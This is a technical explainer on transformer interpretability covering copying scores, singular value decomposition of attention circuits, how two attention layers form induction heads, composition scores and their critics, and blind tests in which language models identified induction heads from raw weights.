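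The lengths of the embedding vectors can also distort the top-1 rate. Suppose W_U is the transpose of W_E, so that each entry of the direct-path table W_U W_E is the dot product of two embedding vectors. If one token has the vector (1, 0) and another has (3, 3), the first token adds 1 to its own logit and 3 to the other's, because the other vector is longer. Yet no table built this way has negative eigenvalues. In an online discussion, Arora reported that GPT-2's direct path almost always gave the input token as the top output, while GPT-Neo's always gave the token with the longest vector.

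The measures disagree on small examples:

| Toy OV circuit | Eigenvalue score | Trace | Tokens that raise themselves | Tokens that are their own top output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tokens favour token 1: [[4, 3], [−2, −1]] | 1 | 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Tokens mainly swap: [[1, 5], [5, 1]] | 0.2 | 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| One embedding is much longer: [[1, 3], [3, 18]] | 1 | 19 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
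| One strong copier: diagonal 10, −1, −1, −1 | 0.54 | 7 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

In the trained one-layer models, all the measures pointed towards copying. Elhage and colleagues kept the eigenvalue statistic as their working definition, though they didn't consider any of the measures fully robust.

Measuring heads one at a time can also understate how well a layer copies. Suppose two heads have these OV circuits:

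```
head 1      head 2      sum
[3 1]       [0 0]       [3 1]
[0 0]       [1 3]       [1 3]
```

Each head has a top-1 rate of 50%, because head 1 favours token 1 whatever it attends to, and head 2 favours token 2. The sum of their tables has a rate of 100%. Adding the tables assumes that both heads give the source token the same attention, which can't be determined from the OV weights alone.

To compare one head with two, code written in 2023 by the programmer Mihonarium adds the OV matrices of two copying heads in a model's second layer, which gives a combined rank of up to 128. The code also trains a new W_O and W_V of rank 64 from random values, with copying as their only task and the model's embedding and unembedding held fixed. If this trained head copied nearly every token, rank could not explain why a real head copied fewer. The code defines top-1 and top-5 rates for this test but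 includes no results.

A low rank doesn't by itself prevent a perfect top-1 rate. If each token has its own unit vector on a circle, and each table entry is the dot product of two of these vectors, the table has rank 2. Every token is then its own top output, because its product with itself is 1 and its product with any other token is smaller. With 50,000 tokens on the circle, though, a token's neighbours receive almost exactly the same increase as the token itself, so the copying would be useless in practice. A head with 64 dimensions has far more room to keep tokens apart.

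### Singular value decomposition

Copying statistics can't describe a head that turns one kind of token into another. Singular value decomposition is a more general summary, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

M = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + ...

For an OV circuit, each v_k is a list of weights on source tokens, and each u_k is a list of weights on output tokens. Attending to a token with a large weight in v_k changes the logits in proportion to u_k. The singular value σ_k, which is never negative, gives the strength of the pattern. The v_k are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the u_k. Unlike an eigenvector, which has to be the same on both sides, v_k and u_k can differ, so the decomposition can represent a head that raises the names of capitals after the names of countries.

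An OV circuit of rank 64 has at most 64 such patterns. Keeping only the strongest k gives the closest approximation of rank k, as measured by the sum of squared errors over all entries. We can find the patterns without building the full table by decomposing the tall factor A and the wide factor B separately, then combining the results in a 64 × 64 matrix. Multiplying A and B in the opposite order would give the wrong singular values, for the same reason that it gives the wrong Frobenius norm.

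The matrix [[4, 3], [−2, −1]] shows how singular values differ from eigenvalues. Its singular values are about 5.47 and 0.37, and the first pattern accounts for 99.6% of the sum of squared entries. That pattern has source weights (0.82, 0.58) and output weights (0.91, −0.40). Attending to either token therefore raises token 1 and lowers token 2, which the perfect copying score does not show.

With 50,000 tokens, people usually read a pattern by listing the tokens with the largest weights on each side and looking for a theme. Researchers have since done this with full language models. The decomposition produces the lists, but a person still has to judge whether they mean anything and, if so, what. A theme that fits the top ten source tokens may not fit the other 49,990, which together can account for most of the weight. The most positive and most negative weights both matter, because reversing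 the signs of u_k and v_k together leaves the pattern unchanged. The method also treats every token equally, however rare it is in real text.

Because the patterns must be at right angles to each other, they can mix themes that a person would keep separate. Suppose a head copies two topics equally strongly, France and cooking, and their word lists overlap. The strongest pattern is then the sum of the two lists, and the next contrasts words about France with words about cooking. If the lists didn't overlap, the two singular values would be equal, and any rotation of the two patterns would be an equally valid decomposition. Whether a pattern showed "France" or "France plus cooking" would then depend on the software, not the model.

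## How do two attention layers form an induction head?

In a one-layer model, every head reads only token embeddings and position vectors. Heads in a second layer read a residual stream that already includes the first layer's output, so they can use information that earlier heads have moved. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. Without it, a second layer would only add more skip-trigrams. *formalizing composition*, a LessWrong post, makes the same point about any number of layers, with the example that two layers of 12 heads would be equivalent to one layer of 24 if their heads did not communicate.

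### Three kinds of composition

A head reads the stream through W_Q, W_K and W_V, so an earlier head's output can enter in three places:

- In Q-composition, the later head builds its query partly from what an earlier head wrote at the destination.
- In K-composition, it builds a key partly from what an earlier head wrote at the source.
- In V-composition, it builds a value partly from what an earlier head wrote at the source.

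Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. V-composition leaves the attention pattern alone and changes what the head moves.

V-composition appears when we expand the logits of a two-layer model into paths. With 12 heads in each layer, the expansion has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head, and 144 paths through a first-layer head h and then a second-layer head g. Each of the 144 has the form

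Σ_j (A^g A^h)_ij (W_U W_OV^g W_OV^h W_E) t_j

This is the formula for an ordinary head, with A^g A^h as the attention pattern and W_OV^g W_OV^h as the OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues therefore call such a pair a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous position, for example, the virtual head reads from two positions back. They often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and suggested that virtual heads may already read from that position. In their small two-layer models, though, virtual heads contributed little.

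Q- and K-composition act on the attention scores, which then pass through softmax, so they don't reduce to a single head in this way. We have to expand the scores separately.

### The second layer's score has 169 terms

Write e_i for the embedding W_E t_i. After the first layer, the stream at position i is

x_i = e_i + Σ_h Σ_k A^h_ik W_OV^h e_k

With 12 heads, this is a sum of 13 terms: the token's own embedding and one output per head. A second-layer head computes its score as x_i^T W_QK x_j, which multiplies each of the 13 terms on the query side by each of the 13 on the key side. The product has 169 terms:

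| Query side | Key side | Number of terms | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| own embedding | own embedding | 1 | none |
| own embedding | output of a first-layer head | 12 | K |
| output of a first-layer head | own embedding | 12 | Q |
| output of a first-layer head | output of a first-layer head | 144 | Q and K |

(The count leaves out the position vectors, which would add a fourteenth term to each side.)

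The simplest induction head needs only one of the 12 K-composition terms. For a first-layer head h, the term is

Σ_k A^h_jk · t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_OV^h W_E) t_k

The matrix in brackets is a table that relates tokens to tokens, like the QK circuit of a one-layer model. The attention pattern A^h determines which token k we look up in it. This pattern generally depends on the text, so we can't calculate the term from the weights alone. But if h is a previous-token head, nearly all of A^h_jk falls on k = j − 1, whatever the text. The sum is then approximately the table entry for the present token t_i and the token t_{j−1} just before the source. The second-layer head can therefore attend to a source position based on the token before it.

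### START, the, cat, sat, the

Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat the", with a special START token in front, and the model has to predict the next token. "The" has occurred before, and "cat" followed it.

In this example, the vocabulary consists of these four tokens, and the residual stream has eight dimensions. Four dimensions record the token at the current position. The other four start empty, and the previous-token head in the first layer fills them by attending one position back and copying the token recorded there. At "cat", the stream then contains "cat" as the current token and "the" as the preceding token. START has no earlier position, so there the head can attend only to START itself.

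The second-layer head compares the token at the destination with the note at each source. Its QK matrix has a single nonzero block:

```
                      source token   source note
destination token          0             8·I
destination note           0              0
```

Here I is the 4 × 4 identity matrix, so the score is 8 if the destination's token equals the source's note, and 0 otherwise. For the final "the", the results are:

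| Position | Token | Note | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | START | START | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | the | START | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | cat | the | 8 | 0.999 |
| 4 | sat | cat | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | the | sat | 0 | 0.0003 |

The exponential of 8 is about 2,981, and the four zeros contribute 1 each, so "cat" receives 2,981/2,985 of the attention. The head's OV matrix reads the token dimensions and raises the logit of the corresponding token. If the OV entry from "cat" to itself is 5, the head multiplies the odds of "cat" by nearly 150.

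The note has to be in its own subspace. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), which builds such a circuit by hand, describes the previous-token head as copying a token "after a remapping" by its OV matrix. Suppose the head instead added the previous token's embedding to the same four dimensions as the current token's, and the second layer matched those dimensions with each other. The final position would contain "the" plus "sat". It would match itself on both tokens and score 16, while "cat" would still score 8. The second-layer head would put almost all its attention on the final position and copy the wrong tokens.

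### Why the START token is needed

Softmax weights sum to one, so a head must always attend to something. At "sat", the available notes are START, START, "the" and "cat". None matches "sat", so all four scores are 0 and the head would copy an equal mixture of the four tokens so far.

Elhage and colleagues found that when an induction head has no match, it attends to the START token and does nothing. This can happen if the weights give START a moderate score for every query and a value vector close to zero. If that score is 4 in the example, START gets 95% of the attention at "sat". At the final "the", the matching token "cat" still gets 98% and START gets less than 2%. When they drew attention patterns, Elhage and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector so that attention with no effect, such as this attention to START, would fade from the picture.

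START also prevents a false match at the first real token. If the text began directly with "the", the previous-token head at that position could attend only to "the" itself, so the note there would be "the". The later "the" would then match both the first word and "cat", with about half the attention on each.

### Two conditions on the weights

The example makes two demands on token tables:

1. The table W_E^T W_QK W_OV^h W_E, where h is the previous-token head, must match each token with itself. Its diagonal entries must be large compared with the others.
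2. The second-layer head's OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, must copy.

In the toy model, both tables are multiples of the identity matrix. The tables in the 2021 models have low rank, so they can only approximate this. One can compute both tables from the weights and test the conditions without running the model, provided one knows which first-layer head attends to the previous token.

This algorithm is more powerful than the copying in one-layer models because neither condition refers to a particular pair of tokens. A one-layer copying head repeats "perfect" after "looks" because training put that combination into its QK table, whereas an induction head repeats "cat" after "the" because "cat" followed "the" earlier in the text. It would do the same for two tokens that never occurred together in training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe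 this as decoupling the two tokens, though they say some heads may specialize in certain kinds of tokens.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two attention layers with one head each can carry out the induction head algorithm without any MLP layers.

### Why one layer is not enough

An induction head at the final "the" should attend to "cat" in "START the cat sat the" but not in "START a cat sat the". In a one-layer model, the key at "cat" depends only on the token and its position, which are the same in both texts. The query at the final "the" is also the same, so the attention score is too. The attention weight on "cat" can still differ because it also depends on the other tokens' scores, but no head can give "cat" a higher score for following "the".

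Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They gave each head a trainable number s between 0 and 1 and replaced each key with a mixture of itself and its predecessor:

k_j ← s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1}

A single layer can then match on the preceding token without help from another head. The group measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Ordinary one-layer models showed little improvement, but those with the mixed keys did improve, and deeper models acquired the ability earlier in training. The group took this as evidence that induction is the minimal mechanism for a large gain from context, but warned that larger models might rely on other mechanisms as well.

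The argument about "cat" covers only one head, and several heads can sometimes do together what none can do alone, as with the two heads that cancel each other unless "keep" is present. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove a limit that holds for any arrangement of heads. The task is to output, for each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. If a one-layer transformer with h heads, embedding dimension m and p bits of precision does this correctly for every sequence of length n over three symbols, then hmp must grow at least in proportion to n.

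The proof turns the transformer into a message between two people. Alice has a list of k bits. Bob has a number and must name the bit at that place in the list. Only Alice may send a message, and since she doesn't know which bit Bob needs, she has to send at least k bits. They now write a sequence in which Alice's bits alternate with slots that Bob fills. He puts "?" in front of the bit he wants and 0 in front of the others, and the sequence ends with another "?". If the bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is

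0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

A model that solves the task outputs 0 at the end, because 0 followed the earlier "?", and 0 is the bit Bob wanted.

Each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all positions. In a one-layer model, the key and value of a bit depend only on the bit and its position, so Alice can compute her share of the average without knowing Bob's number. For each head, she sends Bob a vector of m numbers and a total weight, which takes a constant times hmp bits in total. Bob adds his own share and computes the answer. The message must contain at least k = (n − 1)/2 bits, so hmp must grow at least in proportion to n. The argument fails with a second layer, because the key of a bit can then depend on the slot in front of it, which only Bob knows.

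The theorem holds even when the queries, keys and values can be any functions of token and position, and any function can turn the result into an output, so adding an MLP layer after the attention layer would not help. Sanford and colleagues cite two-layer constructions in which the number of heads and the dimension stay constant and the precision grows only as the logarithm of n, as long as there are no more symbols than positions. A one-layer transformer must therefore be exponentially larger than a two-layer one.

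However, the bound doesn't rule out one-layer induction at the scale of the 2021 models. With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits of precision, the product is about 147,000, while Alice needs to send only 1,023 bits for a text of 2,047 tokens. The theorem also applies to models that are right on every sequence, whereas a language model gains from being right on most. Olsson and colleagues report that one-layer language models don't form induction heads in training, and the simple argument about keys explains this better than the bound does.

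### Other circuits for the same task

A head that matches a single token often has several candidates. In "START the cat sat a cat ran the cat", both "sat" and "ran" follow an earlier "cat", so each gets about half the attention. A further term in the score can break the tie. This term passes through the previous-token head on the query side and through a head that attends two positions back on the key side, so it compares the token before the present one with the token two places before the source. The token before the final "cat" is "the", which matches the token two places before "sat" but not the "a" two places before "ran". If this match also adds 8, the score of "sat" rises to 16 while "ran" stays at 8, and "sat" receives more than 99.9% of the attention. Elhage and colleagues saw some two-layer models develop a head that attends slightly further back than the previous token, and presumed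 that it served this purpose.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) studies how far back two layers can match, using Markov chains, which are random sequences where the next token depends only on the last k tokens. To predict such a sequence, a model has to find earlier occurrences of the last k tokens and use what followed them. Earlier work had shown that three layers with one head each can do this for every k, and the paper proves that two layers are enough.

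Another circuit uses Q-composition, and its first-layer head copies a position instead of a token. At the final "the" in "START the cat sat the", this head attends to the earlier "the", at position 2, and copies the position vector p_2 to the current position. The second-layer head uses p_2 to form a query that matches position 3, so it attends to "cat" and copies it. With sinusoidal position vectors, W_QK can shift the position by one through a rotation, as it does in heads that attend to the previous position. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) calls the first-layer head a duplicate-token head and shows that a psychological model of how people recall lists can be rewritten as this kind of induction head.

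The duplicate-token head can copy a position only if the residual stream contains it. The 2021 models and models with rotary encoding keep positions out of the stream, so this circuit isn't directly available in either. According to *Induction heads*, an illustrated walkthrough of induction circuits, the Q-composition version also seems to form less easily than the K-composition version. A model might in principle compute positions itself and store them in the stream, but the walkthrough's author knew of no evidence that any model does so for this purpose.

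Some models need Q- and K-composition together. Masked diffusion language models fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so the position to be predicted contains only a mask, with no token from which to build a query. In "the cat sat the [mask]", a first-layer head has to copy information about "the" to both "cat" and the mask, and the second layer then matches the two copies. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found this circuit in six such models, along with a mirror image that matches on the following token. In the selected induction heads, the term that passed through the first-layer head on both sides added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score of the correct source, and every other term added less than 2.4. The copying was far from perfect. In one induction head, for example, attending to a token raised that token's logit more than any other for only about one in five tokens in the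 vocabulary.

### Three numbers that make an induction head

A trained network could satisfy the two conditions with the matching and copying scattered across its weights. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, looked for the arrangement that training produces in a very small model. It had two attention layers with one head each, no MLP layers, 32 tokens and 32 positions. Each input was a list of item-label pairs followed by a repeat of one item, and the model had to give that item's label.

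Unlike the 2021 models, this one had position vectors in its residual stream. Muşat and colleagues multiplied its weights by the token and position embeddings, and by the versions of those embeddings that each head writes. Apart from some noise, each resulting table had one dominant diagonal line. In the first layer, the line linked each position to the one before it, which is the pattern of a previous-token head. In the second layer, it linked each token to the copy of itself that the first head had stored, which is the matching condition. In the output table, it linked each token that the second head retrieved to its own logit, which is the copying condition.

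To explain why training leads there, they simplified the task and the architecture further. Items, labels and positions became random vectors of dimension D. Each item shared a position vector with its label, but the label's copy had its two halves swapped, so that the model could learn to connect them. Each attention layer had one merged query-key matrix and no value or output matrices. It appended its output to the stream instead of adding it, so that nothing could overlap, and a final linear layer produced the answer.

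This model has 28D² parameters, or 114,688 if D is 64. Muşat and colleagues prove that training changes them along only 19 directions for any D. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each update averages over the whole data distribution, and that the distribution has no preferred direction. Rotating all the item vectors, for instance, doesn't change the distribution, so it can't change the average gradient either. Only multiples of the identity stay the same under every rotation. Each block of the weights can therefore grow only as a number times the identity or, where positions are involved, as a combination of the identity and the swap of halves. The blocks that can grow have 3 such numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output.

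Of the 19 numbers, three became large in the experiments. One makes each label attend to its item, another makes the final item attend to the label that has stored a matching item, and the third outputs that label. When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 at zero, the induction head emerged in much the same way, and slightly sooner. The limit of 19 is a theorem, but the evidence that three are enough is experimental. Both results depend on data without any of the regularities of language. All items are equally common, none resembles another, and none predicts its label in advance, so the model has no bigrams or skip-trigrams to learn instead.

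The three numbers also grow in a fixed order. Muşat and colleagues prove this for a still simpler case, where only these three numbers can change, all the input vectors are perpendicular, and the question is always about the last pair. The output number grows first. Before the heads have learned where to attend, they return an average over the whole list, which includes the correct label, so copying that average already reduces the error a little. The matching number grows next, because even untrained attention adds a little information about each item to its label. The number behind the previous-token step grows last, although the other two depend on it to work well. The time needed for all three to grow increases with the square of the number of pairs, so a list twice as long takes about four times as much training.

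## Can induction heads be found without running the model?

Anyone who knows the induction algorithm can look for it in a model's weights by checking whether one table matches tokens and another copies them. Elhage and colleagues first had to find the algorithm, which they did using both the weights of a small two-layer model and its behaviour on text.

From the weights, they had:

- composition scores, which measure how strongly a second-layer head reads what a first-layer head writes
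- the eigenvalues of the matching table and the copying table

From running the model, they had:

- attention patterns on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*
- attention patterns on a repeated sequence of random tokens
- an ablation, which removed whole classes of paths and measured how much the predictions suffered

### The composition score

Let h be a head in the first layer and g a head in the second. Head g can use h's output only if g reads the directions of the residual stream that h writes to. To measure this, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the two heads' matrices and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. For K-composition, where g builds its keys from h's output, the score is

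‖W_QK^g W_OV^h‖ / (‖W_QK^g‖ · ‖W_OV^h‖)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm. The Q-composition score replaces W_QK^g with its transpose, and the V-composition score replaces W_QK^g with W_OV^g.

We can try this on the toy model that completed "the cat sat the", with four dimensions for the current token and four for the note about the previous one. Here h is its previous-token head and g its induction head:

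```
W_OV^h = [0  0]    W_QK^g = [0  8·I]    W_QK^g W_OV^h = [8·I  0]
         [I  0]             [0   0 ]                    [ 0   0]
```

The norms are 2, 16 and 16, so the K-composition score is 16 / (16 × 2) = 0.5. The Q- and V-composition scores are zero because g's queries and values read only the token dimensions, which h does not write to.

A score of 0.5 is the highest possible for this pair, because it uses four equally strong directions. When r equally strong directions line up perfectly, the score is 1/√r, which is 0.125 for a head with 64 dimensions. Randomly oriented matrices also overlap by chance, scoring about 1/√d in a stream of d dimensions, or 0.036 when d is 768. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. Most heads in the trained model scored much lower than random matrices.

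With 12 heads in each layer, there are 144 pairs, each with three scores. In the diagram that Elhage and colleagues first published, the only composition that stood out was K-composition between one first-layer head and some of the second-layer heads. They concluded that most of the other heads could be treated roughly as a larger collection of skip-trigrams. It was still unclear what the few connected heads were doing.

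### The error in the diagram

The diagram was partly wrong, because the group's software had calculated the Frobenius norm with the matrices in the wrong order. Written out in the four original matrices, with W_Q and W_K from g and W_O and W_V from h, the norm they wanted and one of the norms they computed instead were:

```
intended:   ‖ W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V ‖
computed:   ‖ W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T ‖
```

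Both products contain W_K W_O, which is large when g's keys read what h writes. The second also contains W_V W_Q^T, which is large only when g's queries read the same directions as h's values. An induction head and its previous-token head meet this condition because the induction head looks up the current token, the previous-token head copies the previous token, and both read token identity from the same part of the stream.

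Other kinds of composition need not meet this condition. Suppose we change the toy head g so that its query reads the note at the destination instead of the token. It then attends to positions preceded by the same token as the current position. Its keys still depend entirely on h, and the correct score is still 0.5, but the computed norm is zero. In effect, the faulty code searched for induction and filtered out much of the other composition.

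In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition elsewhere. Two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this fits their account of more complex induction heads, which match on more than one preceding token. Someone starting from the correct scores would therefore have had more connections to explain than the first diagram showed.

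### What the runs showed

The composition scores identified connected heads but not what they did, so Elhage and colleagues examined the heads' attention patterns. On the Harry Potter paragraph, the first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and less to the present token and the one two places back. The connected second-layer heads often attended to an earlier copy of the next token. This was easiest to see in the names "Dursley" and "Potters", which the tokenizer splits into several pieces. The group also calculated how much one of these second-layer heads added to the logit of the actual next token, and showed several places where the head helped the prediction.

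Elhage and colleagues also tested the heads on a harder text than a famous paragraph. They drew tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence so that it appeared three times. Ordinary word statistics don't help predict the tokens in such a text, so a head can't rely on learned pairs. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token. The group called this "pretty strong evidence" for their hypothesis.

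Attention patterns don't show how one head depends on another. If an induction head at the second "the" attends to "cat", its pattern links "the" to "cat" but doesn't show that the head attends to "cat" because of the token before it. The previous-token head's pattern doesn't show that a later head depends on it either. Elhage and colleagues suspected that gradient-based methods would also miss this dependence. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to the key barely changes the softmax output, so the gradient is small and these methods attribute little to the preceding token. The composition scores showed the connection between the two heads.

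### Measuring the importance of paths

The scores showed no significant V-composition between any two heads, but many weak virtual heads could still matter together. Elhage and colleagues checked this by removing all the virtual heads at once.

A virtual head has no output of its own that one could set to zero. It exists only as a term in the expanded equation. The group got round this by running the model several times on the same text:

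1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream instead. Only the direct path reaches the logits.
3. Run it with the same patterns, and let each head add the output saved in the previous run. This brings in the paths through one head. Save the new outputs.
4. Repeat with the new outputs, which brings in the paths through two heads.

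An example with a single number in the residual stream shows why this works. Suppose the embedding is 1, the first-layer head multiplies what it reads by 2, the second-layer head multiplies what it reads by 3, and both heads attend only to the current position.

| Run | Added to the stream | Final value | Outputs saved for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 2 and 9 |
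| 4 | 2 and 9 | 12 | none needed |

In run 3 the second-layer head reads 1 + 2 = 3 and computes 9, but it adds the 3 saved earlier, when it had read only the embedding. The path through both heads is therefore excluded until run 4, where it contributes 6 and brings the final value to 12, the same as in the ordinary model. In the real model, the loss is used instead of the final value, and the drop in loss from one run to the next measures what each class of paths contributes.

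Paths through two heads reduced the loss only slightly. Elhage and colleagues then divided the single-head paths by layer, and the result suggested studying the second-layer heads. These results don't measure how important K-composition is to induction. The ablation removes only what one head copies from another. It uses attention patterns from the complete model, so in every run the second-layer heads attend where they normally would, including any effect the previous-token head has on their attention.

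The weights alone do not determine how much a path lowers the loss, because that also depends on how often the path helps on real text. Two heads can have a high composition score for a pattern that rarely occurs.

### Do the eigenvalues confirm the mechanism?

If the induction hypothesis is right, the K-composition table W_E^T W_QK^g W_OV^h W_E should match each token with itself, and head g's OV circuit should copy. Elhage and colleagues tested both with the eigenvalue score they had used for copying heads in one-layer models, and plotted every head with one score on each axis. All the induction heads were in the corner where both scores are strongly positive.

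Elhage and colleagues raised the objection that this is circular, since they had noticed these heads because of their large K-composition and then offered the K-composition table as evidence about them. They answered that a large K-composition does not have to be positive. The way they chose the heads also did not favour positive OV circuits.

The toy model bears them out. Suppose the previous-token head writes its notes in one of three ways:

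| Note written for each token | Composition score | Eigenvalue score of the matching table |
|---|---|---|
| the token itself | 0.5 | 1 |
| the token with its sign reversed | 0.5 | −1 |
| the next token in a fixed cycle of four | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the top row gives an induction head. With reversed signs, the head would avoid the positions it should attend to, and with the cycle, it would match "the" with some other word. The composition score is the same in all three cases because a norm does not depend on the signs or arrangement of the entries. The software error does not weaken this reply, since the quantity computed by mistake was also a norm.

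As with copying heads, positive eigenvalues are strong evidence but not proof. They also concern only one term of the attention score. The check shows that this term would produce matching if h attends to the previous token, but not that it outweighs the other terms on a given text.

### How much of the discovery came from the weights

According to the paper, Elhage and colleagues used the weights to narrow the search, guessed the algorithm from attention patterns, tested the guess on random tokens, and returned to the weights to check the mechanism. They therefore found the connected heads and confirmed how those heads work together without running the model, but they ran it to work out what the heads were for.

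Some of the evidence gathered by running the model could have come from its weights instead. For example, a first-layer head's preference for the previous position is visible in its position tables. Someone might also have arrived at the hypothesis itself by noticing the diagonal in the K-composition table. But that table has 2.5 billion entries and is only one of the matrix products that a two-layer model allows, so the diagonal is easy to notice only for someone who already has a reason to build the table.

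Later searches can start from the known algorithm, which leaves the narrower question of whether the weights are enough to identify the induction heads in a model that nobody has run. Other researchers later used a method called causal scrubbing to test a separate question, how well the algorithm accounts for what those heads do.

### Comparing directions instead of sizes

The composition score can be large even when two heads share few directions. If two heads overlap in only one of their 64 directions, but that direction dominates both matrices, their score is close to 1. Two heads that share all 64 directions equally score 0.125. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) criticise the score on this ground in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They also found that simplifying the weights with standard preprocessing changes the score substantially.

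Their alternative, the Projection Kernel, ignores the sizes of the weights. For K-composition it compares two subspaces of the stream, the one that the earlier head's W_O writes to and the one that the later head's W_K reads. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the direction in each subspace that makes the smallest possible angle with a direction in the other.
2. Repeat this with directions perpendicular to those already chosen, until the subspaces have no directions left.
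3. Add up the squared cosines of the angles.

The Projection Kernel of two 64-dimensional subspaces ranges from 0, when they are perpendicular, to 64, when they are the same. If both are built from the same set of perpendicular axes, it equals the number of axes they share. In the toy induction model, h writes to the four note dimensions and g's keys read the same four, so the Projection Kernel is 4, the maximum for two four-dimensional subspaces. At the size of the 2021 models, two random 64-dimensional subspaces would score about 64²/768, or 5.3.

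Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the two measures on an open two-layer attention-only model from TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models. Unlike the equations of 2021, this model includes layer normalization. They picked out its two strongest previous-token heads and its two strongest induction heads, and looked at the K-composition between the layers:

| | Projection Kernel | Composition score |
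|---|---|---|
| Links from the two previous-token heads to the top induction head | both large | one large, one small |
| Other pairs of heads | all small | noisier, many relatively large |

The Projection Kernel gives a clearer picture on this model, and someone using it alone would have found the top induction head and both of its sources. However, it showed no strong link to the second induction head, either because that head gets its information another way or because the measure failed to detect the link. The comparison covers only one model.

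The Projection Kernel gains clarity by ignoring the earlier head's W_V and the later head's W_Q, but it therefore can't distinguish a head that copies token identity into the shared directions from one that copies something else. Like the composition score, it measures whether the earlier head could pass information to the later one. A check such as the eigenvalue test is still needed to identify that information.

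Yamagiwa and colleagues object that the composition score changes if one inserts an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two heads, even though the product stays the same. The same operation can also change the Projection Kernel. If one head writes along (1, 0) and another reads along (1, 1), the squared cosine is 0.5. Halving the second coordinate of the stream and doubling the weights that read it changes the directions to (1, 0) and (1, 2). The squared cosine falls to 0.2, although the second head receives the same number. Rotations of the stream affect neither measure.

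### Blind tests with language models

In November 2026, researchers began to test whether a language model could do the whole search. In a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examine the weights of smaller networks. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises their results and repeats the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Neither the blog post nor Kundu's single-author preprint has been peer reviewed.

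In one test, Takehi and colleagues gave Astra only the four middle blocks of each of three small character-level transformers, without the embedding or unembedding. Kundu reports that Astra listed exactly the copying heads the team had measured in all three models. It also named the training language (Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, or English) in both of its attempts on each model. Kundu notes that the post describes no grading rules or controls.

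For the replication, Kundu trained three new models on the same three kinds of text. Each had four layers with six attention heads per layer and, unlike the 2021 models, MLP layers. Claude received about 7.1 million weights under neutral names, with the embeddings, position vectors, final normalization and unembedding removed. It could do any calculation on the weights in a Python session, except pass an input, even a made-up vector, through the network or a single layer. Kundu fixed the grading rules before the first run, and afterwards checked every suspicious piece of code by hand and found that none of it ran the network.

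The correct answers came from running the models. Kundu gave each complete model a string of random characters followed by a copy of the same string. For each character in the second copy, Kundu measured how much attention each head gave to the character that had followed its earlier occurrence. A head counted as an induction head if this averaged at least 0.3. In two of the models, no head reached that threshold when the characters were drawn uniformly, so Kundu drew them with the frequencies of the training text instead, and made this choice before Claude saw anything. Each model then had one induction head, in the last layer, with scores of 0.52 for Python, 0.36 for Japanese and 0.57 for English.

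Claude made five attempts on each of three models and named the right head in all 15. It often named other heads too, so its average F1 score was 0.70. F1 combines the share of named heads that are correct with the share of correct heads that were named, and is 1 for a perfect answer. On the Japanese model, Claude named only the right head in all five attempts. On the Python model, it named the same four heads every time, which gives an F1 of 0.4.

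A reader who knew only that induction heads tend to appear late could do fairly well on the Python model, since four random picks from the six heads in the last layer would include the right one two-thirds of the time. The ranking is better evidence, because in every attempt each head Claude named had a higher measured induction score than every head it left out. Its extra choices were therefore the next-highest scorers, even though they scored only between 0.03 and 0.19. The 15 attempts covered only three networks, and Claude mostly gave the same answer each time it saw the same one, so the attempts were not independent. All three networks had an induction head, so the test doesn't show whether Claude would have reported one in an untrained network.

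Claude largely used the 2021 method. In every attempt it multiplied out the query-key and output-value matrices of each head, examined their eigenvalues or singular values, and computed composition scores against a baseline of random matrices. It then checked later heads for a match with the preceding token. The instructions suggested none of this, but Claude used the term "K-composition" every time. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University, says in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra's abilities probably arose only because its training included earlier experiments by people. If the same is true of Claude, the test hid which heads were induction heads, but Claude's training had already covered what such heads look like. The test then shows that the known method works on four-layer models with MLP layers, but not that a reader of weights would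 have invented it.

The Python session probably mattered too. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a language model had to read a network's raw numbers without running code. The paper describes what the model did as "local arithmetic plus priors" rather than tracing how information flows through the weights.

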